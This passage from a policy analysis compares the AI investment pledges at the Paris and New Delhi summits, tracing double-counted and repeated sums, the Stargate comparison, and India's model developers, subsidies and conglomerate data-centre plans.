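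Most of the investment announced at Paris was Emirati or Canadian. The four American investors in the table account for about €17.5 billion, or 16% of the total. Apollo is an asset manager, and Digital Realty and Equinix are closer to landlords, since they lease space in their data centres to other companies. "US tech money" is therefore a poor description of the investment.

American technology companies may still be among the main users. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for the French corporate watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, found that Digital Realty's centres in Marseille run servers for Microsoft, Thales and the French government. Lahaye argues that France's data-centre policy mostly benefits foreign companies, despite the government's talk of digital sovereignty. The ownership figures support this, and even Data4, which began as a French company, now belongs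 to Brookfield.

Iliad's €3 billion is less than 3% of the total, and Iliad is the only French investor with a precise published sum. The opposition used this almost at once. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a far-right member of parliament, accused Macron of begging at the Grand Palais, the summit venue, "to extract €109 billion from the Emiratis and the Canadians", according to the Assemblée nationale's record of *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*. He exaggerated, since those two sources supplied at most €70 billion, but he was right about where most of the money was to come from.

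### Five days of announcements

The French government announced the investments in stages. On Thursday 6 February, Macron and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, signed an AI agreement in Paris. The Élysée announced that the Emirates would put "billions of euros" into a campus, according to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). News of Brookfield's €20 billion followed on Saturday 8 February. Macron gave the combined total on television on Sunday 9 February and repeated it at the Grand Palais on Monday 10 February, when the summit opened.

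The two largest pledges and Amazon's, which together made up between 65% and 70% of the €109 billion, were already public before viewers heard the total in the interview.

A repeated pledge is a sum announced at a summit that a company or government had already made public, in whole or in part. The Emirati and Brookfield pledges meet this definition, but they became public only a few days before the summit and were plainly part of the same campaign, so calling them repeated makes the announcement sound more recycled than it was. The government got several days of headlines from one set of deals by spreading them out.

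Amazon's pledge is a clearer case, because the company had announced the €1.2 billion nine months earlier at Choose France, the annual summit where the French president courts foreign companies. But the government's May 2025 press pack presents the €109 billion as additional to €7 billion for AI and data centres from the 2024 Choose France summit. Either the Élysée counted only the other €4.8 billion of Amazon's plan, or it counted the €1.2 billion twice. Equinix had also announced investments at an earlier Choose France, so part of its pledge may be old as well.

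The government counted some of the February money again at Choose France in May 2025, when it announced a record €40.8 billion across all industries. It acknowledged that three of these investments, together worth €20.8 billion, followed up promises from the AI summit. It did not list the three together, but Brookfield's €10 billion for Cambrai, the first €8.5 billion for the Emirati campus and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty add up to exactly that sum. Adding the February and May totals therefore counts €20.8 billion twice, just over half of the May figure.

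In the follow-up, Brookfield promised at least 300 MW at Cambrai in the short term, but the €10 billion is still a maximum, tied to its ambition of reaching 1 GW.

### Was it a French Stargate?

Stargate is a venture by OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it in January 2025, less than three weeks before the Paris summit. The partners planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years, according to Evertiq's *Stargate on the Seine*.

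Macron told the channel France 2 that the €109 billion was the "equivalent for France" of Stargate. He made the argument more fully in his speech, saying the sum was "at the right scale" when the French and US markets were compared.

He was right on the headline numbers. Stargate's $500 billion was worth about €485 billion at the time, so the French total was 22% of it, while the French economy is about a tenth the size of the American one. The comparison also holds with the lower Emirati figure and the French money spread over five years instead of four, which would make France's annual investment about 15% of Stargate's.

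Stargate was one project in the United States, whereas Macron was adding up the plans of many investors across France. The largest American technology companies spent about as much on data centres and computing power in 2024 alone as France expected over several years. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), from the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, gives the American spending figure and reports that it had grown by more than 35% in a year. A fair comparison would set the French total against all planned American investment, and on that basis France was well behind.

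The think tank also argued that, to keep up, France needed at least a tenth of America's AI computing capacity, in line with the relative size of its economy. It put that at 5 to 6 GW by 2028, at a cost of €200–250 billion. The French edition of the paper, also from Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), gives a higher cost of €250–300 billion. The Paris total would cover between 36% and 55% of the cost, depending on the estimate. The paper is a call for more investment, so its target is demanding, but the cost is plausible. It works out at €40–50 billion per gigawatt, not far above the €36 billion reached by adding the Mistral chip price to Brookfield's building costs.

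The two plans also shared an investor, MGX, which was backing both Stargate and the French campus, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. Macron presented the French plan as a way back into the race with the United States, but its largest investor was also funding the US project.

Macron's figure was unusually large for Europe. The large German announcements of 2024 that BeBeez cites were €3.2 billion from Microsoft and €8.8 billion from AWS, though each company would pay only for its own plans.

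### The two European totals

Two larger figures came out during the same summit, and both covered the whole EU.

The EU AI Champions Initiative was a private plan in which some 20 investors, companies and start-ups pledged to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years, Desmarais reported. General Catalyst, a Mistral shareholder, led the group. More than 60 European companies also signed up, including Airbus, Siemens, Volkswagen and Spotify, but a company could support the initiative without pledging part of the €150 billion. The group also planned to work with the European Commission on a "drastically simplified" set of rules for AI, starting with a discussion with selected chief executives.

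In Paris on 11 February, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion from public and private sources. In her speech she counted the companies' €150 billion towards this and offered to add €50 billion. A combined total of €350 billion therefore counts the companies' money twice. The French total may also overlap with the European ones, since an investor could count the same data centre near Paris towards both.

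Private investors were to supply three-quarters of InvestAI. The public part included a new €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing AI models. Some of that money would come from the EU budget, but in February 2025 the EU had not yet agreed the budget this required. In November 2025, the Cour des comptes warned that carrying out the Commission's AI announcements still depended on the EU adopting its next long-term budget, due to start in 2028.

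## Which Indian companies did the Delhi summit put forward?

India promoted two groups of companies at the New Delhi summit. The first was its developers of AI models, above all the start-up Sarvam AI and the publicly funded BharatGen, which gave the government Indian-made AI to show. The second was large established businesses: the conglomerates Reliance, Adani and Tata, the engineering company Larsen & Toubro, and IT firms such as Infosys. These businesses were to build and own India's data centres and bring AI to customers. France, by contrast, had one obvious champion, Mistral, and relied mostly on foreign investors to pay for data centres.

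### Three models in three days

BharatGen launched its Param2 model on 16 February, the summit's opening day, as Padmanabhan reported in *'Most real-world use cases don’t need trillion-parameter AI'* (2026). Sarvam followed on 18 February with two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, according to Padmanabhan's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar told the audience, "Today we show we can bring our own AI to a billion Indians," according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani AI Launches Advanced AI Models at the IndiaAI Summit*. Gnani AI, which specialises in speech, also launched a model at the summit.

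| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training data | Estimated training compute | Artificial Analysis score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | about 10 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ operations | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²³ operations | 12 |
| Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | about 22 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ operations | None listed |

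All three models cover 22 Indian languages and English. They are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks and so need less computation to run than if they used every sub-network. The compute column uses a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. Even the largest figure is about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. These are not frontier models in the sense used at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

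Sarvam AI's own tests and outsiders' tests give different impressions of its larger model, Sarvam 105B. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the model matches or beats most models of its class. It scores 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems, but the three rival models in the same table all score 97% or more, so the test hardly separates them. On fixing real software bugs it scores 45%, behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 50.6% and the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air at 57.6%. The announcement also gives two scores for the smaller model on one mathematics competition, 80.0% and 88.3%. The higher score matches the larger model's and is probably a copying error.

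Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) placed the larger model behind several open models of similar size, including GLM-4.5-Air at 23, Mistral Small 4 at 27 and gpt-oss-120b at 33. On a difficult test of coding and command-line use, it scored 1.5%, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam 105B also tended to attempt questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of declining them. It did better on some tasks that require using tools over many steps. The new models were still a clear advance for Sarvam, which trained them from scratch. Its previous model, an adaptation of Mistral Small, scored 8.

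Sarvam has a stronger case in Indian languages. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, and used two American models to evaluate the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote reference answers, and Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers in pairs. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, though the margin deserves some caution because Sarvam designed the test. Sarvam also designed its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to use fewer tokens per word in Indian languages, which makes the model cheaper to run for its intended customers.

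BharatGen is much harder to judge. The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* describes a government-supported project to build models that need little data, for languages that global developers serve poorly. The entry for BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) on the government's model portal lists no test results. It gives a limit of 4,096 tokens at a time, against 128,000 for Sarvam 105B. It also lists a licence that forbids commercial use, which is odd for a publicly funded model meant to offer Indian companies an alternative to OpenAI and Google.

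The portal showed only 94 downloads of Param2, but BharatGen's page on Hugging Face, where most developers look for open models, showed about 37,600. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, argues that most practical uses don't need a trillion-parameter model. He may well be right about tasks such as translation, but without published scores a buyer cannot tell whether Param2 is good enough for those tasks.

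### What the IndiaAI Mission gave the developers

The government supports both developers through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion (a little over $1 billion). It helps mainly by subsidising computing. Private companies supply the chips, and Indian start-ups and researchers pay a subsidised rate of about ₹65 (well under a dollar) per GPU-hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

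Sarvam says it trained both summit models entirely in India on computing power from the mission. The Indian cloud company Yotta operated the cluster, which NVIDIA says had more than 4,096 of its H100 chips. BharatGen also used NVIDIA software to build its model. The Indian champions therefore depend on an American chip company, as Mistral does.

By July 2026 the mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, including Sarvam's, BharatGen's and Gnani's, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Most of the computing subsidy has gone to model builders like these. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 subsidy approvals up to October 2026. Sixteen approvals for model builders accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%. Researchers, students and fellows received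 0.8%, and some of their subsidies were only ₹18.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan conclude that India is backing a few visible companies instead of creating the conditions for an industry. The percentages alone don't prove this, because training a large model costs far more than a student project and would take up most of any fair allocation. Their stronger complaint is that committees hand out scarce computing power, and that independent researchers and smaller companies struggle to get any of it. Sahdev objects to subsidizing computing, arguing that it gets cheaper without government help, whereas nobody else will pay to collect data in India's many languages.

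The subsidies are small by international standards. All the model builders together received a little over $100 million, while Mistral borrowed $830 million for a single purchase of chips. In June 2026 the Indian state was preparing to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation that month, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

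India also set a target of 100,000 government-backed chips by the end of 2026. In August, Sahdev put the number at more than 38,000. The mission had taken more than two years to add those chips and would have had to add about 62,000 more in five months, so it was very unlikely to meet the target unless the published count was badly out of date. The chips would not necessarily all serve Indian developers either, because the suppliers were likely to offer capacity to foreign companies too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

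### Why India leaned on its conglomerates

Sarvam was too small to announce investment on the scale of Paris, so a government that wanted to match those announcements needed larger companies. Sarvam reached a valuation of $1.5 billion only after the Delhi summit, and even that was about a quarter of what Mistral was worth when Macron promoted it.

Reliance and Adani both announced very large data-centre programmes at the Delhi summit. They are the kind of giant company that a French minister said France lacked. Reliance owns India's largest mobile network, and Adani runs power stations and ports. Both have their own land, electricity and customers, and can borrow against businesses that already make money. Government subsidies have drawn Tata and other companies into making chips in the state of Gujarat, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026).

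Distribution matters more in India too. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month there, so a company needs many customers to earn much, and a mobile operator already bills hundreds of millions of customers. IT firms can distribute AI to businesses in a similar way. Infosys and Tata's IT arm already install and maintain software for companies around the world, and can now sell them AI as well. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, Bordoloi (2026) recommends this approach for the country as a whole. He points out that India built a large services industry on computers and the internet without having invented either.

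However, the technology these companies distribute is often foreign. At the summit, Infosys announced a partnership with Anthropic, Tata with OpenAI, and Larsen & Toubro with Nvidia. Promoting a domestic distributor therefore keeps some of the revenue and the customer relationship in India, but it doesn't make the country less dependent on American models or chips.

India has also lost customer relationships to foreign companies before. The state promoted a national payments system, UPI, as public infrastructure, but Google and the American retailer Walmart lead the market for payments made through it, as Mishra (2026) notes in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*. Given that experience, it is reasonable for the government to want Indian companies to sell AI services, even if they start with other people's models.

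### The exhibition and the robot dog

The Paris summit was mainly a conference, and its chief means of promotion were a television interview and a speech. The Delhi summit also had a public exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, where visitors could try Indian products. The exhibition gave small companies more publicity than a policy session could.

*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the opening day, organisers cleared exhibitors out around midday without warning so that Prime Minister Narendra Modi could visit, and kept the gates closed until about 6 p.m. While they were out, someone stole the display devices of Dhananjay Yadav, founder of the Indian wearables company NeoSapien. The police later recovered them.

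Modi also appeared on stage with the heads of leading AI companies, who joined hands for a photograph meant to show unity. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic declined to hold each other's hands, and that became the picture people shared. Such appearances associate a government with successful companies without committing either to anything. Modi said afterwards that the whole world had praised India's potential.

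Staff from Galgotias University presented a robot dog at their exhibition stand as their own creation, though it was a commercially available Chinese product. Government sources confirmed to Nolan that the organisers told the university to leave after this came out.

Galgotias was able to pass off a foreign product as Indian at an official event. The organisers had not checked the claim beforehand, but they acted when the truth emerged. The case doesn't show how many of the other 300 exhibitors exaggerated, and Galgotias was not one of the developers the government had selected for support. Sarvam's claims are also much easier to check than claims made at an exhibition stand, because anyone can download its models and test them, as Artificial Analysis did.

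Sinha (2026) argues in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the whole summit, like the one in Paris, was a trade event whose main goal was private investment in domestic AI. He cites an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, which found that the theme of "democratising" AI had not made more room for rights, privacy or discrimination. Sinha wrote on the third day, before the summit produced its declaration, but his description of the organisers' priorities fits the exhibition and the prominence they gave to company heads.

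### Can a country be sovereign with someone else's AI?

Kratsios replied to Mensch that sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, including American systems, an argument also meant for India. He rejected global governance of AI and urged countries to pursue "a sovereign AI capability". On this view, a country harms itself if it insists on a weaker domestic model when its hospitals and companies could use a better one. Sarvam's test scores lend this argument some support.

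Critics answer that a country that buys systems it cannot audit depends on the seller. A buyer of a closed American model can test its answers but cannot inspect its weights or training data, or keep it running if the supplier withdraws it, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. "Owning" is also a strange word here, since the customer rents access to a model that the developer keeps.

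Nobody can switch off an open model from abroad, and open models also partly address the objection about audits. An Indian ministry can inspect the weights of Sarvam 105B, or of a Chinese or American open model, but it usually cannot see the training data.

Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, argues that India should prioritize bargaining strength in supply chains over self-sufficiency. Countries that need something India supplies have a reason not to cut India off. This is more realistic than making everything at home, at least for hardware. But it works only if India supplies something that is hard to replace, and in AI India is so far mainly a large buyer. That gives it some leverage, but less over a government that is willing to lose sales when it restricts exports for security reasons.

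Indian policy contains elements of all these positions. During the summit India signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led effort to counter China's dominance of critical minerals. Mishra calls this a blow to India's talk of data sovereignty, and Sinha argues that India has often dropped its tougher digital policies under American pressure. A kinder interpretation, based on Bhandari's reasoning, is that India joined to gain a place in a supply chain it could not build alone. Yet in August 2026 the government opened a $13.4 billion fund for the chip industry, more than ten times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and its IT minister hoped for self-sufficiency in chips within about six years.

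### Sarvam after the summit

Sarvam AI announced in June 2026 that it had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million (*Announcing Series B*, 2026). The IT firm HCLTech supplied $150 million of this, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn*, giving one of India's established technology companies a direct stake in a model developer. Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that Sarvam took $345 million of the $399 million that Indian-language AI start-ups raised in 2026. Sarvam's valuation is still only about a sixteenth that of the French company Mistral.

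BharatGen has kept a lower profile. It has continued to update its entries on the government portal. These are mainly small language models and speech tools, and most have fewer than a hundred downloads there.

In November Sarvam released an upgraded 105B model, priced at ₹25 per million output tokens. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the model's test results are comparable to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. Sarvam's launch of Token Factory on 16 November, the same week, attracted far more attention. The service runs AI models for other businesses on chips in India and charges by the token. Six of the eight models it offered were Chinese, one was Google's and one was Sarvam's.

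A day later, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned that relying on foreign models could turn India into a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The warning was awkward because Sarvam, which Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls the "poster child" of Indian AI, was itself selling access to Chinese models. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), critics asked why a company that received public support was selling its competitors' work.

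In Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar replied that Token Factory runs on chips Sarvam obtained privately, and that the company had used the government's subsidy to train its own 105B model. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government agreed Sarvam had not misused its support. This answers the accusation that taxpayers were paying to host Chinese models, but it is still embarrassing that a national champion needs those models to offer customers a competitive range.

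Bordoloi defends Token Factory as a way for Sarvam to earn money while it works on better models. Mistral also lists Chinese models beside its own, and Token Factory lets Indian customers keep their data on machines in India. In August Sarvam was planning to have a trillion-parameter model within six months, nearly ten times the size of the one it launched at the summit but still smaller than the largest American and Chinese models. It should therefore become clearer soon whether the revenue leads to a stronger Indian model.

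## What was pledged at Delhi, and how much of it was new?

Indian officials and news outlets put the investment linked to the New Delhi summit at $200 billion, $240 billion, $250 billion or $360 billion. The lowest figure began as a forecast, and the highest appears to include money that Adani expects other companies to spend. Only the $240 billion figure matches an itemised list of pledges. Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion of that, or 87.5%. Most of the Delhi money was Indian, whereas most of the Paris money was to come from abroad. The largest American sums had already been announced in 2025.

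### Four totals for one summit

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, gave the $200 billion figure early in the summit week, before Reliance announced its plans there. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) describes it as money in the pipeline that India hopes to receive "over the next few years". The pipeline includes $67.5 billion, about a third of the total, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already pledged in late 2025.

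Other accounts give a shorter period. The government's Press Information Bureau reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion within two years. Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported the same and added that the money would cover the whole industry, from energy and data centres to applications. By the Friday, Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* also put the pledges made at the summit at more than $200 billion. The figure was now being used both as a forecast and as a total of announced pledges.

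On 20 February, Vaishnaw told a press conference that infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion, with about $20 billion more in venture capital. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he had just asked two colleagues for the number and thought it was "growing each day". He didn't list the pledges. When journalists asked how the summit's voluntary promises would lead to action, he pointed to "real MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which are seldom binding.

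The $240 billion figure comes from an official statement of 2 March, nine days after the summit closed. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) lists pledges that add up to the same total: $110 billion from Reliance, $100 billion from Adani, $15 billion from Google, and, from two venture capital firms, $10 billion from Lightspeed and $5 billion from General Catalyst.

The official total had therefore fallen by at least $30 billion since the press conference. The missing $5 billion of venture capital matches a pledge by Khosla Ventures that the later list leaves out. It is unclear which infrastructure pledges the government dropped. The list also omits Microsoft's $17.5 billion and Amazon's $35 billion, which together exceed the difference.

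The $360 billion figure comes from Ganguly (2026), *Microsoft, TCS, Reliance, Adani, Yotta and others commit over $360 billion*. The article doesn't explain how the total was calculated, but four of its figures add up to $361.8 billion: $109.8 billion from Reliance, $100 billion from Adani, $2 billion from the cloud company Yotta, and $150 billion that Adani expects its investment to "catalyse" in other businesses. If this is how Ganguly reached the total, no named company has promised about 41% of the money. The headline also names Microsoft, but adding its $50 billion would bring the sum to more than $410 billion.

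### The pledges

The table covers the main announcements. Many of them appear in Eastern Eye's *Tech firms announce multi-billion dollar AI investments in India* (2026), which draws on Reuters, or in Nolan's account of the summit. TCS is Tata's IT company.

| Investor | Sum | Purpose | End date | Status in February 2026 | First made public | In the $240 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (Indian) | ₹10 trillion, about $110 billion | Data centres, renewable power, storage and chips | Seven years from 2026 | Company plan; first site under construction | 19 February 2026; parts in January | Yes |
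| Adani (Indian) | $100 billion | Data centres, growing from 2 GW to 5 GW | 2035 | Company plan | 17 February 2026 | Yes |
| Google (American) | Up to $15 billion | Data-centre campus and undersea cables at Visakhapatnam | 2030 | Memorandum of understanding; repeated pledge | October 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft (American) | $17.5 billion for India; $50 billion for the Global South | Data centres, training and operations | 2029 for India; 2030 for the Global South | Company plan; Indian part a repeated pledge | December 2025 for India; February 2026 for the Global South | No |
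| Amazon (American) | Over $35 billion | All its Indian businesses | 2030 | Company plan, announced elsewhere | December 2025 | No |
| Yotta (Indian) | Over $2 billion | Computing hub with Nvidia chips | None given | Company plan | February 2026 | No |
| Blackstone and others (American-led) | $600 million | Shares in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up | None given | Equity investment | February 2026 | No |
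| General Catalyst (American) | $5 billion | Venture capital | Five years | Investor's plan | February 2026 | Yes |
| Lightspeed (American) | $10 billion, or close to $1 billion | Venture capital | None given | Investor's plan | February 2026 | Yes, at $10 billion |
| Khosla Ventures (American) | $5 billion | Venture capital | None given | Investor's plan | February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI with TCS | None published | Data-centre capacity for OpenAI | None given | Customer agreement | February 2026 | No |
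| AMD with TCS | None published | Up to 200 MW of AI computing | None given | Expanded partnership; conditional ceiling | February 2026 | No |
| Nvidia with Larsen & Toubro | None published | Large AI data centre | None given | Proposed venture | February 2026 | No |

Reliance and Adani pledged all but $30 billion of the official total. American companies pledged the rest, and half of that is a pledge Google had already made.

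### What Reliance and Adani promised

Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, announced the larger pledge from the summit stage. He promised ₹10 trillion over seven years, starting in 2026, and called it "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital" rather than speculation, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026). He gave few details about the spending. Construction had begun on data centres at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and he expected more than 120 MW there to come online in the second half of 2026.

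The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated the remaining details, according to Free Press Journal's *Reliance Industries Ltd Pivots To AI With $110 Billion Investment Plan* (2026). It expected the money to cover 10 GW of renewable power, energy storage and chips as well as data centres. It put the cost of the first gigawatt at Jamnagar at $12–15 billion, excluding energy. At that rate, the 120 MW that Ambani promised for 2026 would cost under $2 billion, less than 2% of the pledge.

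The estimate per gigawatt is also less than half what a French site would cost if its chips were bought at the price Mistral paid. Morgan Stanley expects partnerships with Meta and Google to reduce how much Reliance has to spend, so the partners may be buying some of the equipment.

Reliance would need to spend nearly $16 billion a year on average, more than its operating cash flow of $14–15 billion. Morgan Stanley thought it might have to raise $4–5 billion a year from assets such as its telecoms fibre. The burden is heavy but not absurd, since Reliance carried out telecoms and consumer investments between 2014 and 2021 that the bank considers comparable in scale.

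Reliance had already announced some of the money it pledged at Delhi in February. At a conference in Gujarat in January, Ambani promised ₹7 trillion for the state over five years, according to Outlook Business' *Vibrant Gujarat*. His plans included the Jamnagar data centre and a very large solar project in Kutch, and he mentioned both again in his Delhi speech. The January sum also covered Reliance's other business in Gujarat, so the overlap is probably well below ₹7 trillion. Even if Reliance had counted all of it again, ₹3 trillion (about $33 billion) of the Delhi pledge would still be new.

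Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), which the company sent to both of India's main stock exchanges, gives no annual budget and names no lenders. It separates Adani's own $100 billion from another $150 billion that the company expects to follow in areas such as server manufacturing and cloud services. Adani calls the combined $250 billion an "ecosystem". This total is unrelated to the $250 billion figure the minister gave three days later.

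The two conglomerates' figures also cover different things. Reliance's pledge includes renewable power, while Adani mentions $55 billion for renewables on top of its $100 billion.

Adani's data-centre plan builds on campuses with Google in Visakhapatnam and with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune. AdaniConneX, the company's data-centre joint venture, is one of Google's partners in building the Visakhapatnam hub. If Adani counts the cost of its buildings there and Google counts what it pays Adani to use them, the $240 billion includes some money twice. Neither company has published enough to show how much.

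### Could $200 billion arrive in two years?

Reliance's $110 billion over seven years averages $15.7 billion a year. Adani's $100 billion averages $10 billion a year if the period runs from 2026 to 2035. If both companies spent evenly, their combined investment over two years would be about $51 billion, roughly a quarter of what Vaishnaw expected in that time.

Other companies could hardly make up the rest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would add about $29 billion from two years of spending under their Indian pledges, even counting Amazon's warehouses and Microsoft's training programmes. General Catalyst would add $2 billion. Even if Lightspeed, Khosla, Yotta and the investors in Neysa spent everything they had promised within the two years, using the higher figure for Lightspeed, the total would be only about $100 billion.

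Early spending will probably be lower than these averages. Morgan Stanley expects Reliance to spend more in the later years, once the first sites are running. Adani has even longer before it must commit most of its money.

The pledges do not support the Press Information Bureau's report that $200 billion was likely to "flow into" India over two years. Vaishnaw may have meant that companies would announce projects worth that much in the period, not that they would spend the money. That is plausible, since Reliance and Adani alone announced more than $200 billion within three days.

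The long time spans also make the gap between Delhi and Paris look larger. The $240 billion is a little over twice the €109 billion that Macron announced, but if the French money arrives over five years and Lightspeed also invests its money over five years, the Delhi pledges come to only about 40% more per year.

### Which American money was new?

The Visakhapatnam hub is the clearest example of a repeated pledge. Google (2025) announced it on 14 October 2025, four months before the summit, as an investment of about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030. The plan included a gigawatt-scale data centre, new energy supplies and a landing point for undersea cables. The News Minute's *Google to invest USD 15 billion in Vizag data center* reports that the head of Google's cloud business said "up to" $15 billion, and that Google signed a memorandum of understanding with Andhra Pradesh.

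Google acknowledged that the investment predated the summit, describing it in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) as "recently announced". The Indian government still counted it among the summit's commitments. *Google Announces $15 Billion ‘America-India Connect’ Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, attributed the whole sum to a cable project that Google had added that week.

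The hub could arguably be counted anyway, because Google had announced it at an event billed as a preliminary to the summit, with Vaishnaw and India's finance minister present. But a reader who saw the $15 billion in a list of summit pledges would reasonably have assumed it was new money.

The cable project did enlarge the October plan by adding undersea routes from India to Singapore, South Africa and Australia, but Google gave no price for them. Google also launched two $30 million funds, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. Both are open to applicants worldwide, and together they equal 0.4% of the hub investment.

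Microsoft's $50 billion figure was new, but it covered the whole Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Indian part dated from December 2025, when Microsoft promised India $17.5 billion for 2026 to 2029, on top of $3 billion announced earlier that year. That money covers training and operating costs as well as data centres. At the summit the company only "reiterated" it, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

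The wider figure may not mean an increase in spending either. Smith and Crampton write in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that Microsoft is "on pace" to reach $50 billion by the end of the decade. In its last financial year, it put more than $8 billion into data centres serving these countries and more than $2 billion into programmes for schools, charities and training. Five years at that rate come to $50 billion. The $2 billion also includes discounts on Microsoft's own products, which most people would call forgone revenue rather than investment.

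Amazon's pledge is the hardest to attribute to the Delhi summit. Amazon (2025) announced on 10 December 2025, at its own annual event in New Delhi, that it would invest more than $35 billion in India by 2030. The sum covers all its businesses there, and its aims include exports and jobs as well as AI. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) said the total included about $300 million for its delivery network and for workers' safety, health and finances.

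Amazon also included employees' pay in the nearly $40 billion it said it had already invested in India. If it counts the next $35 billion the same way, some of that will be wages. The government was right to leave Amazon out of its March list, and it would be a mistake to treat the full $35 billion as a data-centre pledge.

None of these three hyperscalers announced a new sum for data centres in India during the summit. Most of the new American money pledged in stated amounts came from investment firms.

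The Blackstone-led purchase of shares in Neysa is small, but it has a named recipient and a stated amount. The venture pledges are vaguer. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), a summary of a chief executives' round table, puts Lightspeed's commitment at close to $1 billion, a tenth of the official figure. If the lower figure is right, the government's total should be about $231 billion, with Reliance and Adani accounting for 91% of it.

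Start-ups had yet to receive much of this. Venture firms invested a combined ₹1.6 billion (about $18 million) in five young companies at the summit's pitching contest, according to Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*. Anirudh Suri, who runs an Indian venture fund, told CNBC that he had seen less venture and private equity money for Indian AI entrepreneurs than he might have hoped, Tech Wire Asia reported.

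### Deals about customers and offices

Several of the best-known American companies came to Delhi mainly to find customers. As part of its Stargate programme, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of TCS's new data-centre business. Tata is building the data centres, with OpenAI as a tenant, and plans to expand them towards 1 GW. The official statement listed Tata among the top investors but gave no figure for its investment.

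Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and told the summit that India had become its second-largest market. Its partnership with Infosys will help Indian organisations use its Claude models. The office and the partnership bring Anthropic closer to its customers, but they cost very little compared with a data centre, so they add almost nothing to the investment totals.

AMD and Nvidia sell chips, so their deals would bring them revenue. AMD expanded an existing partnership with TCS to deploy up to 200 MW of computing. The chips for 200 MW would cost around $6 billion at the price Mistral paid. AMD's prices may differ, and 200 MW is a maximum, but the deal could be worth more than some of the pledges in the official total. Nvidia's venture with Larsen & Toubro was still a proposal.

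India's World's *Business-to-Business Deals at India AI Impact Summit 2026* argues that agreements like these were the summit's real strategic value, because they turn capital into working capacity. This is partly right, since a tenant like OpenAI makes it easier for a data-centre owner to borrow, just as advance customers make it easier for Mistral. But the argument depends on how much capacity the tenant must pay for and for how long. Neither OpenAI's nor AMD's deal came with a published price.

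### Pax Silica

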